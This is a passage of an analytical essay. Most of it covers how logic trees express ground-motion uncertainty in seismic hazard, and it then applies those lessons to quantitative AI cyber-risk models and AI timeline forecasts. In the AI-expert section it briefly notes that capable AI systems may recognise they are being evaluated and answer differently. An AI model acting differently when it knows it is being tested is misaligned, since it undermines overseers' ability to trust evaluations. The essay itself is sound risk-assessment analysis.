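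Branches that predict similar shaking for some earthquakes can still give a wide range of hazard, because the hazard at a site is a sum over many magnitudes and distances. Suppose that small nearby earthquakes and large distant ones each occur once a century, and that both have a central median of 0.25 g and an aleatory scatter of 0.57 natural-log units. The branches all agree on the nearby earthquakes, but their medians for the distant ones range from 0.17 to 0.37 g (±0.40 natural-log units). The annual rate of exceeding 0.5 g then ranges from 0.0014 to 0.0042, a factor of three. If nine tenths of the earthquakes were nearby, the range would shrink to a factor of 1.3. At Sizewell, no single combination of magnitude and distance dominates the hazard, but a site beside one very active fault could be much more exposed to pinching.

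### A judgement about width

One objection to backbone trees is that they replace judgements about models with a judgement about a number. The lower limit of 0.2 at Sizewell is one such number. Bommer has raised three difficulties with using the NGA-West2 models as a benchmark: their spread tends to shrink as magnitude increases and data become sparser, they cover a much larger region than most studies need, and more than half of their ground-stiffness values are estimated rather than measured. The first suggests that the limit is too low for large earthquakes, while the other two suggest that it could be too high for a small area with good measurements.

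Comparing studies can also become circular. If each new team chooses a width close to those of earlier teams, a shared underestimate will persist, and each comparison will make the width seem adequate.

Defenders of backbone models can reply that choosing a suite of published models also sets a width, but less visibly. With a backbone, a reviewer can ask why σμ is 0.40 and work out the effect of other values. In Toro's approximation with k = 3, mean shaking exceeds median shaking by 14 percent for a σμ of 0.30, 27 percent for 0.40 and 45 percent for 0.50. This reply is a good argument for making the choice explicit, but it doesn't show which of the three values to use.

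### Rival shapes

A second objection is that scaling cannot correct a curve of the wrong shape. In the Sizewell comparison, for example, the British model predicts that shaking hardly decays between about 50 and 100 km, because waves reflected from the base of the crust arrive there. The Chiou and Youngs model has no such plateau, and scaling it would never produce one. Large British earthquakes may not show the plateau, however. The British model's data came only from small earthquakes, and an earthquake above magnitude 6 may rupture so much of the crust that the effect disappears.

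The width of a backbone tree can also be too uniform. In the European backbone, σμ does not change with magnitude, and in the Sizewell backbone, it is nearly constant across all magnitudes and distances at short periods. The Sizewell team considered this arguably unrealistic, since simulations based on earthquake physics suggest that the uncertainty depends on both. Several of the trees with more than one starting model have a lower σμ at periods of 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. If this is because the data are better, a constant scale factor overstates the uncertainty at those periods, but if it is because the models share data, these trees understate it.

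Adding branches for spreading and attenuation gives a backbone tree more than one shape. An effect that the developers did not consider is harder to account for, and a suite of published models offers only limited protection against such an omission.

Bradley, Bora and colleagues (2024) describe an example of this problem for subduction earthquakes in *The Ground-Motion Characterization Model for the 2022 New Zealand National Seismic Hazard*. Shaking is weaker behind the volcanic arc because waves that cross the wedge of mantle above the sinking plate lose more energy than waves that travel along the plate. Three recent models, built by separate teams from a large international database, had no term for this difference in the versions used for New Zealand.

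The New Zealand team therefore adjusted all three models, along with a backbone model developed for the country. *Hazard Sensitivities Associated with Ground-Motion Characterization Modeling for the New Zealand National* (Bora, Bradley and colleagues, 2024) reports that the adjustment lowered peak-acceleration hazard by 20 to 30 percent in the northwest of the North Island. The published models all shared the omission, so differences among them could not have revealed it.

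### Errors that move together

A constant scale factor raises or lowers the predicted shaking from every earthquake together. Published curves often cross, so a model that predicts stronger shaking than another for one earthquake may predict weaker shaking for a different one. These differences partly cancel in the hazard sum, so a backbone tree can give a wider range of hazard than a suite with the same σμ.

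As an example of how large the effect can be, suppose the nearby and distant earthquakes from the Sizewell discussion each occur once a century, with a central median of 0.25 g. Both trees have two equally weighted branches. For each kind of earthquake, one branch predicts a median of 0.37 g and the other 0.17 g, so σμ is 0.40 everywhere in both trees. The table gives the annual rates of exceeding 0.5 g.

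| Branch | Nearby earthquakes | Distant earthquakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone, scaled up | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | 0.0061 |
| Backbone, scaled down | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| Published model with fast decay | 0.0030 | 0.0003 | 0.0033 |
| Published model with slow decay | 0.0003 | 0.0030 | 0.0033 |

The two backbone branches differ by a factor of 11, while the published models give exactly the same total. The mean rate is 0.0033 in both trees, because it depends only on the range of predictions for each kind of earthquake. The objection therefore applies to the percentile curves but not to the mean.

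The source of the error determines which tree gives better percentiles. If the average stress parameter in a region is higher than expected, high-frequency shaking will be stronger in both nearby and distant earthquakes, so a branch that predicts stronger shaking for one should also do so for the other. An error in attenuation mainly affects distant earthquakes. A tree with separate branches for stress and attenuation, such as the European one, allows for both kinds of error. The agreement between the two published models in the table would mislead an engineer, because nobody knows how strong the shaking from either kind of earthquake will be.

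Bradley and colleagues reduced the spread of New Zealand's two backbones, reasoning that errors for different earthquakes are only partly correlated. Reducing the spread also lowers the mean rate, as the same example shows. If the errors for nearby and distant earthquakes were independent, the standard deviation of the total rate would fall from 0.0028 to 0.0020. Moving the backbone branches in from ±0.40 to ±0.28 achieves nearly the same reduction, but lowers the mean rate from 0.0033 to 0.0028. Adding branches in which one kind of earthquake causes stronger shaking than expected and the other does not would narrow the percentiles without changing the mean.

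### A misplaced centre

Any error in the central model carries over to every branch of a scaled backbone. For example, a tree with a σμ of 0.40 might have medians of 0.13, 0.25 and 0.48 g when the true median is 0.40 g. The true median lies within the tree's range, but the tree's mean annual rate of exceeding 0.5 g is 0.0016, less than half the true rate of 0.0035. With a σμ of 0.18, even the highest branch would be too low, at 0.34 g.

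The usual reply is that analysts can test the centre against local recordings and make the tree wide enough to cover the remaining uncertainty. That test can be hard even in a country with many earthquakes, such as New Zealand, where Bradley and colleagues had 32,349 recordings from 5,067 earthquakes above magnitude 3. One of their two new backbones was further from the crustal recordings on average than the published models at short periods, and both were further off at long periods.

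Yet the team kept both backbones, and experts later gave them most of the weight. This may have been reasonable, because the database has few recordings of the earthquakes that matter most for the hazard, those above magnitude 6 within 50 km, and a model that fits small, distant earthquakes badly can still fit large, close ones well. But with so few of these recordings, the team could not confirm the backbones' centres either.

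For large earthquakes, the tree's centre depends on evidence from abroad. Atkinson describes one of the two backbones in *Backbone Ground-Motion Models for Crustal, Interface, and Slab Earthquakes in New Zealand*. New Zealand data constrain it between about magnitude 4 and 7. From about magnitude 7 to 9, it follows a seismological model validated in California for crustal earthquakes and in Japan for subduction earthquakes. An error in applying that model to New Zealand would shift the backbone's central, upper and lower versions together. Including a second backbone and several published models protects against this only to the extent that they were developed differently.

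### New Zealand's mixed tree

New Zealand's 2010 national model used a single ground-motion model calibrated on recordings up to 1995. Its 2022 replacement combines the backbone and suite approaches. For crustal earthquakes, it uses Atkinson's and Stafford's backbones, four NGA-West2 models and an older model adapted to New Zealand. For subduction earthquakes, it uses Atkinson's backbone and the three international models.

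Each model has three branches, placed at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of its uncertainty, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. These branches keep almost the full standard deviation of a normal distribution, but the outer two are less extreme than branches at the 5th and 95th percentiles. The tree therefore has 21 branches for crustal earthquakes, 12 for those on the plate boundary and 12 for those inside the sinking plate. Together they give 21 × 12 × 12 = 3,024 hazard curves for a single model of the earthquake sources.

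The outer branches for the NGA-West2 models had to come from another source. Bradley and colleagues could have used Al Atik and Youngs's estimates of statistical error but chose the larger additions from the 2014 US model. They reasoned that New Zealand has fewer recordings of moderate and large earthquakes than the NGA-West2 database.

A panel of experts set the weights. The team had decided to weight the five published crustal models equally, so the experts only had to divide the weight among that group and the two backbones. They gave the backbones a combined weight of about two thirds, which left each published model with roughly 0.07. They could weight the four subduction models unequally, but all four ended up close to 0.25.

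Bradley and colleagues give several reasons for not using backbones alone. Apart from Canada's 2015 model, nearly all backbone trees had been built for individual sites. New Zealand had never used more than one ground-motion model in its official national hazard model, and the team did not want to change too much in one revision. The team also ran short of time to study how the backbones affected the hazard and how to choose between them. It expects later versions to give backbones more of the weight, or all of it. The team's reasons mostly support caution about a new method and do not establish that a mixed tree is more accurate.

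### Hazard at the same sites

Few published studies calculate hazard with both kinds of tree at the same site. For a single earthquake, the choice makes almost no difference to the mean if the trees have the same centre and width. The suite with medians of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.31 g gives a mean annual rate of 0.00122 for exceeding 0.5 g. A three-branch backbone centred on 0.25 g, with the same σμ of 0.18, gives 0.00123. The small and large trees for the Finnish site also agree closely in mean hazard, which fits this result. If a backbone and a suite give very different mean hazards, the trees therefore probably differ in centre or width.

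Bora and colleagues compared New Zealand's mixed tree of 2022 with the single model it replaced. They kept the 2010 earthquake rates, changed only the ground-motion models, and calculated the shaking with a 10 percent and a 2 percent chance of being exceeded in 50 years. The mean hazard rose throughout the country. At Wellington and at Te Anau, in the southwest of the South Island, the old values were close to or below the 10th percentile of the new tree. At Auckland and Christchurch, they were between its 10th and 90th percentiles.

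An engineer in Wellington who used the 2010 result therefore had an estimate that is quite unlikely under the new tree, and no branches to show how uncertain it was. The comparison cannot show how much of the increase came from the backbones, because the new tree also contains seven newer published models and one model adapted earlier.

The team also changed some models after seeing the hazard those models produced. Shaking on soft soil becomes less variable when it is very strong, but three of the four subduction models, including Atkinson's, did not include this effect. Reducing their scatter lowered the hazard by 10 to 20 percent in the regions where it was highest. Bradley and colleagues had physical grounds for this correction and for the one behind the volcanic arc, but they also say that the hazard was unrealistically high without them. Checking results can reveal an error shared by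 every branch, but it can also shift the centre of a tree towards what the analysts expected, unless they look just as hard for errors when the hazard seems too low.

### Observations set against the European model

Evidence from outside the tree avoids this problem but is hard to get. *Testing the 2020 European Seismic Hazard Model (ESHM20) against observations from Romania* (Manea, Danciu and colleagues, 2025) compares how often shaking in 12 cities exceeded 0.1 g and 0.2 g with the range of counts that the model predicts. The predicted hazard also depends on earthquake rates, so a mismatch alone would not show that the ground-motion tree is the cause. Romania is also unusual because many of its strongest earthquakes occur deep beneath the Vrancea region, and the European team had to adapt its method for them.

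Counts of this kind can miss large errors. Suppose the model predicts that shaking in each of 12 cities will exceed 0.1 g once a century, or six exceedances in total over 50 years. If the predicted shaking is 30 percent too weak and k is 2, the true rate is about twice as high. A test at the 5 percent level would reject the model at 11 or more exceedances and would detect the error about two times in three. But one earthquake can shake several cities, and if the 12 cities provided only as much information as four independent ones, the test would detect the error about one time in five.

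*Evaluating the 2020 European Seismic Hazard Model (ESHM20) using ShakeMap-derived ground motion* (2026) compares the European model with maps of estimated shaking for Greece. The maps use ground-motion models to fill the gaps between instruments, so the comparison is less independent than one with recordings alone.

In November 2019, an earthquake of magnitude about 4.9 caused damage near Le Teil, in southeastern France. The nearest instrument, 15 km from the epicentre, recorded a peak acceleration of 0.045 g, but numerical modelling of the rupture suggests that the peak near the fault was between 0.3 and 1.9 g. The European model gives 0.04 g on rock at Le Teil for an annual exceedance frequency of 1 in 475. Stronger shaking at one town does not contradict the model, since about ten in every hundred towns should exceed their own 1-in-475 value in any 50 years. Choosing a town because an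 earthquake has just damaged it also makes an exceedance almost certain.

In *Can Damage Observations from the 2019 Le Teil (France) Earthquake Challenge ESHM20*, Trevlopoulos, Gehl and Negulescu (2024) tested what the components of ESHM20 predict for that earthquake. They simulated 1,000 patterns of shaking for each of five published locations of the rupture, with depths from 1 to 11.5 km. They then converted the shaking to macroseismic intensity, a scale based on effects such as damage. Investigators had assigned Le Teil an intensity of 7.5. With one of the two conversion equations, the simulations for the three locations at depths of 1 or 2 km gave intensities close to 7.5, and those for the deeper locations gave lower ones.

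The damage estimates matched the observations less well. A simulation using the European ground-motion tree predicted heavy or very heavy damage to about 33 of 2,778 buildings (1.2 percent). The inspection records, which Trevlopoulos and colleagues converted to damage grades using their own rules, put 84 buildings in the two worst grades. They attribute the differences to factors outside the models, such as the location of the hypocentre. This is plausible, but it also makes damage a weak test of a ground-motion tree, because an error in the earthquake's depth, the building data or the assumed strength of the buildings could produce the same mismatch.

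Existing ground-motion models may also not be useful for earthquakes like Le Teil, according to the researchers who modelled its rupture. The earthquake was exceptionally shallow, but its stress drop was typical of deeper and larger earthquakes. If they are right, widening the branches would help only if the extra width happened to cover the missing effect.

Precariously balanced rocks provide evidence over much longer periods. Rood and colleagues estimated how much shaking would have toppled certain rocks, and used this to remove or downweight branches that predict such shaking too often. According to Trevlopoulos and colleagues, this method always lowers the estimated hazard. A rock that is still standing can only show that the upper branches are too high, not too low.

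### When every branch has the same flaw

According to Zaccagnino and Sornette (2026), in *Physics-Based Seismic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, analysts who use logic trees assume that the real behaviour of earthquakes lies somewhere among the available models, although those models may all leave out important physics. They argue that the spread of the models does not show how far their average is from reality. If that distance is much larger than the spread, the stated uncertainty is a severe underestimate.

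Published models can share errors because they have similar structures, as well as because they use the same data. An analyst can make a backbone tree wider than the spread of published models, but still needs some basis for deciding how far those models might be from reality.

Zaccagnino and Sornette propose scoring models by their physical adequacy as well as by how well they fit past earthquakes. Their three criteria are how well a model forecasts large earthquakes, whether its earthquakes release energy at a rate consistent with the measured deformation of the crust, and whether it reproduces the clustering of real earthquakes. They convert each model's scores to a measure of trust between 0 and 1, which they use as its weight. They also widen each model's forecast by an amount estimated from how its errors change with magnitude.

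They tried the first criterion on six formulas for how often earthquakes of different magnitudes occur in Southern California. They fitted the formulas to data from 1981 to 2009 and tested them on earthquakes from 2010 to 2025. The score weights each earthquake by its seismic moment, so a magnitude 7 earthquake counts about 32 times as much as a magnitude 6 and 1,000 times as much as a magnitude 5.

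When Zaccagnino and Sornette treated the region as a whole, a formula in which the largest earthquakes become progressively rarer had a trust of 0.99, while the most elaborate formula had 0.06. When they divided the region into 144 cells, the elaborate formula's trust rose to 1.00 and the other's fell to 0.52. They attribute the reversal to real differences between places, since some cells contain major faults with characteristic large earthquakes. Because the results depend so heavily on a few events, chance may also have played a part. The trust values for the whole region add up to well over one, so an analyst would have to rescale them before using them as probabilities.

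The experiment concerns how often earthquakes occur, so it is not direct evidence that ground-motion models share a serious flaw. The missing attenuation behind New Zealand's volcanoes is a clearer example of such a flaw, and seismologists could correct it because they already knew about the effect and had data to estimate it. Using Zaccagnino and Sornette's method for an effect that nobody has identified would mean inferring the size of the error from the way models fail as earthquakes get larger. This would require recordings made close to large earthquakes, which are the scarcest ground-motion data.

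## Whether published AI risk models share the flaw

An AI risk model is a quantitative model of the harm that AI systems could cause, such as the annual damage from cyberattacks carried out with their help. Few exist, and some of the people who build them recommend producing more. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop of 22 experts in fields such as AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modelling, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) favour ensembles, in which analysts compare or average the results of several models with slightly different structures or parameters. They argue that if models built on different assumptions give similar estimates, "confidence in those estimates increases", and that if the estimates differ, analysts can use the differences to identify the assumptions that matter most.

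Jackson and colleagues draw an analogy with weather forecasting, where Bayesian model averaging weights each model by its predictive skill and produces well-calibrated forecasts. Meteorologists can check those weights against the next day's weather, but nobody can do this for catastrophic harm from AI, because the events have not happened and near misses are poorly documented, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone combining AI risk models would have to set the weights by judgement, as the European seismologists did for stable regions with too few recordings for a test.

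### What agreement is worth

Agreement among models is strong evidence for a conclusion if the models would probably have disagreed had the conclusion been false. Suppose several AI risk models each estimate whether annual damage from some kind of attack exceeds $1 billion, and each model is right 80 percent of the time. If an analyst at first thinks the two answers equally likely, one model's "yes" raises the odds to 4 to 1, and a "yes" from each of three independent models raises them to 64 to 1.

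Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the same input determines every model's answer, so that all of them are right or wrong together. After n models have all given "yes", the odds are

(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ)

| Models that all give "yes" | Odds if errors are independent | Odds with a 10% chance of a shared input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
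| 5 | 1,024 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| 10 | About a million to 1 | 9 to 1 |

Once about four models agree, each additional model that agrees makes the conclusion less certain. If ten models were independent and each was wrong one time in five, they would seldom all agree, so agreement among all ten suggests that they share an input.

The workshop paper limits its claim to models built on different assumptions, but it is hard to know how different the models are. Models that differ only slightly in structure could give similar results because they share everything else.

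Jackson and colleagues also argue that agreement on rankings may matter more for decisions than accurate totals. Two models might give different estimates of annual damage and still rank safeguards in the same order. This is a good argument when the shared error changes every estimate by the same factor, because the ranking stays the same even if all the models overstate damage fivefold. The ranking could change if all the models left out something that affects one safeguard more than the others, such as attackers learning to avoid it.

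### The available models

The workshop paper compares two approaches, and six of its 11 authors had worked on one or the other. One comes mainly from SaferAI, a French organisation that studies AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes its six steps. The modeller chooses a scenario, divides it into measurable parameters and estimates the risk without AI. The modeller then chooses indicators of AI capability, such as scores on standard tests, and asks experts how each parameter would change for attackers with an AI system of a given capability. Finally, a computer draws many random values from the experts' estimates and combines them into a distribution of total risk.

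For cyberattacks, the calculation is

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For example, if 100 attackers each made 10 attempts a year, succeeded 5 percent of the time and caused $1 million of damage per success, they would cause $50 million of damage a year. If AI increased the number of attackers by 20 percent, the attempts per attacker by 50 percent and the chance of success to 7 percent, the total would be $126 million. The uplift from AI is the ratio of the two totals, about 2.5.

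*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states and include ransomware attacks on small and large companies and sabotage of small and large infrastructure. With the best AI systems of late 2025, estimated damage rose in seven scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing, and fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

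Each model estimates a different quantity, so the differences between the nine results do not measure uncertainty. A seismologist would not calculate σμ from one model's prediction for a magnitude 5 earthquake and another's for a magnitude 7. The nine results could vary widely even if every one were exactly right, and they could all be wrong in the same direction.

The other approach uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which arrows show how the probability of one depends on the values of others. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using one to judge whether an AI system has made cyberattacks intolerably dangerous. In their phishing example, the variables include how convincing AI-written messages are, how well attackers can target victims, and how many attacks they send. New evidence about one variable updates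 the probabilities of the others. The example shows how to build such a network but gives no estimate to compare with those of the nine models.

Other groups have estimated different quantities. According to the methodology paper by Murray and colleagues, Rodriguez and colleagues studied how much AI reduces the cost of the most expensive steps in a cyberattack. Righetti estimated how the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would change if AI enabled more science students to make a dangerous virus. So there is no suite of AI risk models that all estimate the same quantity, as the five NGA-West2 models do for shallow earthquakes, and no one can calculate a spread.

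### What the models have in common

If researchers did assemble a suite from the existing approaches, its members would share many ingredients.

| Ingredient | Nine scenario models | Proposed Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of an attack | MITRE ATT&CK | MITRE ATT&CK suggested as a framework |
| AI capability | Cybench or BountyBench | Cybench among several tests |
| Parameters without data | Human experts for one model, simulated experts for the rest | Human experts |
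| Mathematical form | Bayesian network | Bayesian network |

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of what attackers do, organised into 14 tactics such as gaining initial access and moving through a network. Cybench has 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for an AI system to find, exploit or repair. Murray and colleagues considered more than 20 tests and rejected most of them, often because the tests used multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model to mark the answers. They acknowledge that the two they kept, Cybench and BountyBench, don't measure skill at deceiving people, although several of the scenarios depend on it.

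Building on ATT&CK has advantages, because it describes real attacks and its common vocabulary makes models easier to compare. But it describes attacks by people. According to the workshop paper, frameworks of this kind do not account for AI systems that act as attackers themselves, or for rapid changes in what AI can do. If attacks by AI systems become important, every model built on ATT&CK could miss them, just as the three international subduction models lacked a term for the weaker shaking behind New Zealand's volcanoes.

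The nine models also share assumptions that could bias their estimates in either direction. All assume that attackers have unrestricted access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities, and none allows for defenders improving their methods in response. These assumptions make the estimates too high if safeguards or defences work. But the models also leave out entirely new kinds of attack and may give too little weight to rare, very costly ones. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so both the direction and the size of the shared error are uncertain.

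The workshop paper suggests standardising parts that many models could reuse, such as taxonomies of attacker behaviour and common sections of networks. This would save work and make results easier to compare. It would also make agreement between the models less informative, which conflicts with the paper's case for ensembles. The paper does not discuss this conflict, but researchers could resolve it by standardising the quantity that models estimate and letting each team choose its own data and methods.

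### Language models in place of experts

The most direct evidence of shared error concerns the experts. Few people are experts in both AI and cybersecurity, and a single scenario can require 50 estimates from each of them, with ranges and reasons. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to estimate the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, they instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human specialist then checked the results for implausible values.

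As a test, the simulated experts assessed the same scenario as the human experts. For probabilities, such as the chance that an attacker completes a step, the simulated estimates differed from the human ones by less than 6 percent on average and by at most 15 percent. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, they were up to 70 percent lower. These differences compounded when the estimates were multiplied together, and the human estimates of the total increase in risk were in some cases more than ten times the simulated ones.

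The simulated experts also agreed with one another more closely than the humans did. Anyone who used spread to measure uncertainty would have concluded that the simulated experts knew the answer better, although their total was far from the human one. The humans may have been the ones who were wrong, but at least one group's total had a large error, because if two estimates differ by a factor of ten, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of more than three.

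Human experts can also share errors, and they are not consistently good at judging their own uncertainty. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38, ranging from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

One error appeared in several of the nine models. The analysts converted each estimate of a quantity into a distribution with a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b, whose mean is

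(a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose that without AI the most likely number of attackers is 10, with a range from 1 to 100 and a mean of 23.5. A simulated expert might estimate that with AI the most likely number is 12, but with a range of only 6 to 20. The mean falls to 12.3, so AI appears to nearly halve the number of attackers even though the best guess went up. Murray and colleagues attribute negative results in five of the nine scenarios partly to ranges that were too narrow in this way, and partly to answers from Claude suggesting that current AI tools would hinder attackers. Comparing the five models with one another would not have exposed the problem, because the same language model produced the estimates for all of them.

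Using language models from several companies might not help much. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time. If a question had three equally tempting wrong answers, independent errors would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, but so did the larger and more accurate models, even across companies and designs. The study covered test questions and job application screening, so applying it to estimates of AI risk is an inference.

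The workshop paper raises a related concern it calls epistemic circularity, in which the systems that supply the estimates are of the same kind as those being assessed. More capable systems may also recognise that they are being evaluated, which could bias their answers. Because human experts are so scarce, the paper does not rule out simulated ones, but it recommends combining the two and testing the results.

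The effect of counting correlated experts separately is easy to calculate. In their proposal for a Bayesian network, Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a sample of a certain size, with a larger sample for a more confident expert. For an estimated probability p and a sample of size n, the standard deviation is

√[p(1 − p) / (n + 1)]

If an expert's estimate of 0.30 counts as 10 observations, its standard deviation is 0.14. If an analyst added five such estimates together, they would count as 50 observations and the standard deviation would fall to 0.06. That lower figure is correct if the five experts are independent, but if all five answers came from one source, the standard deviation should still be 0.14.

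The nine models partly avoid this flaw. For each simulated year, Murray and colleagues drew all the values from one expert, giving the experts equal weight. The result therefore includes each expert's stated uncertainty as well as the differences between experts, which makes it wider than the spread of their best guesses. It is still too narrow if the experts all give ranges that are too small.

No study appears to have measured whether AI risk models as a group understate uncertainty. Such a study would need several models of the same quantity and a later measurement of that quantity, and neither is available. The models' shared ingredients and the gap between human and simulated experts are documented, but the claim that an ensemble's range would be too narrow is inferred from them.

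### Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

Forecasts of AI timelines are a better comparison, because rival groups estimate roughly similar quantities. Several of these forecasts rely on the same series of measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimates each system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

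Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months. The UK AI Security Institute gave 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using the horizon at which systems succeed 80 percent of the time. The forecasting group AI Futures gave 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), and Anthropic gave roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (2026). The three analyses are separate, but all depend on METR's tasks and human completion times, so they are not independent measurements of AI progress.

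*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* describes a correction METR made to its modelling in March 2026. The correction lowered the time horizon estimates for recent systems by up to 20 percent. Anyone who had extrapolated from the January estimates had therefore started too high, and comparing their forecasts with each other would not have revealed the shared error.

This documented shared error is small. A cut of 20 percent is about a third of a doubling. At one doubling every four months, it delays each later point on the trend by about six weeks, or somewhat longer if it also makes the trend less steep. The tasks themselves could cause a larger shared error. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current task set, so any forecast for projects lasting weeks or months extrapolates beyond the reliable data, as a ground-motion model does above magnitude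 8.

Published timelines differ greatly even though they share data. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median date for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among its expert panel and 2047 among forecasters with strong track records. AI Futures expects very capable systems decades earlier. A suite that included both would cover a wide range of dates.

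Part of that width comes from definitions. The institute asks when AI will be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while AI Futures concentrates on the automation of AI research. Two people could both expect automated research in 2030 and the institute's milestone in 2045. If each published a different one of those dates, their forecasts would differ by 15 years even though they agreed on both. In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a median date of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", about four years later.

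The institute's dates also apply only if the milestone arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80 percent likely. Together, the two answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050, so the unconditional chance reaches 50 percent only after 2050. Combining medians from separate questions is only approximate, but it would be a mistake to compare the 2050 figure directly with an unconditional forecast.

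AI timelines are harder to convert to a common definition than the European ground-motion models were, because the time between two AI milestones is uncertain.

Differences in definition therefore inflate the spread of published timelines, but that spread still does not reflect any error the forecasters share. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which would mean that much of the panel is wrong in the same direction.

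### What a backbone would require

A backbone for AI risk would be one model with parts that analysts could adjust separately. The four-factor formula for cyberattacks is a reasonable candidate, since an analyst can change the number of attackers without changing the damage per attack. Murray and colleagues also suggest how to add a missing factor, the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI system. If that chance were 60 percent and attackers without access gained nothing from AI, the estimated uplift would shrink accordingly. This would lower the centre of the estimate, as the stress parameter measured around Idaho did for the logic tree there.

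Each major uncertainty would then need its own branches, with a stated width. The standard deviations in this table are illustrative and are given in natural-logarithm units of annual damage.

| Source of doubt | Standard deviation | Evidence that could inform it |
|---|---|---|
| Damage without AI | 0.5 | Records of incidents and losses |
| Step from test scores to real attacks | 0.7 | Trials of attackers with and without AI |
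| Access despite safeguards | 0.3 | Attempts to get round the safeguards |
| Defenders' response | 0.4 | Losses before and after new defences |

If these uncertainties were independent, the total standard deviation would be 0.99, and damage on a branch at the 95th percentile would be about five times the central estimate. Halving the largest standard deviation would reduce the total to 0.79, whereas removing all uncertainty about safeguards would reduce it only to 0.95. Evaluators could use such figures to decide what to measure next.

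According to the workshop paper, most current AI risk models assume that their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified because an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, likewise find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. If every pair of doubts in the table had a correlation of 0.5, the total standard deviation would be 1.52, and the 95th-percentile branch would have about 12 times the central damage. Estimating the correlations takes a lot of work, since four doubts form six pairs and ten form 45.

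Named branches do not guarantee a good model. Jackson and colleagues propose several ways to test a Bayesian network, such as checking whether it matches established descriptions of attacks, whether experts find it plausible and whether its results correlate with other measures of risk. A network built from those descriptions and those experts' judgments could pass these tests and still be wrong. They also propose testing whether the network predicts new incidents, which is more demanding because it uses evidence from outside the model.

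The widths are the hardest part to set, because the European backbone took its width from differences among regions with many recordings, and AI risk has no obvious equivalent. The closest may be ordinary cybercrime. An analyst could model many kinds of crime committed without AI, using data up to a certain year, and compare the estimates with the losses recorded afterwards. The typical error would be a minimum width for AI-enabled crime, which is unlikely to be easier to predict. This method is suggested by analogy, and nobody seems to have tried it. Workshop participants discussed testing models against past incidents, but warned that damage estimates vary widely between sources. AI-enabled crime may also differ from ordinary crime in ways that past records cannot show, just as quiet regions may differ from active ones.

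Controlled trials could provide another basis. Evaluators already measure how much an AI system improves novices' performance on hacking tasks, and the workshop paper proposes comparing such results with the models' estimates. After enough trials, this would show how far off the experts' estimates usually are. But trials can test only existing systems, and nobody can run a realistic one with a state's best hackers.

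One such comparison is already possible for phishing. According to Jackson and colleagues, in Lohn and Jackson's 2022 model of AI's effect on cyberattacks, AI matched human experts, at a click rate of 30 percent, only under optimistic assumptions about its capabilities. In 2024, Heiding and colleagues tested a fully automated phishing system, and 54 percent of recipients clicked, about the same as for messages by human experts, compared with 12 percent for traditional phishing. AI therefore matched human experts, as it had in the most capable case in the earlier model. This is a single result, and click rates depend heavily on who receives the messages, so it cannot be used to set a width.

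In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological weapons attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk. Thirty years without an attack, for example, would make an average rate above one a decade unlikely. Like a precariously balanced rock that is still standing, this evidence can show that an estimate is too high but not that it is too low. It also comes from a period when attackers had little or no help from AI.

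Modellers could follow the rule Atkinson and Adams used in Canada, which made the uncertainty in the best-studied region the minimum for the others. The best-studied AI scenario is ransomware against small companies, where human and simulated experts disagreed by as much as a factor of ten. Two independent estimates that far apart suggest a standard deviation of about 1.6 in natural-log units, which could serve as a provisional minimum for the eight scenarios that only simulated experts assessed. However, a single pair of estimates is a very weak basis for a standard deviation. Both groups also worked from the same scenario, baseline and two tests, so this minimum would leave out any error in those.
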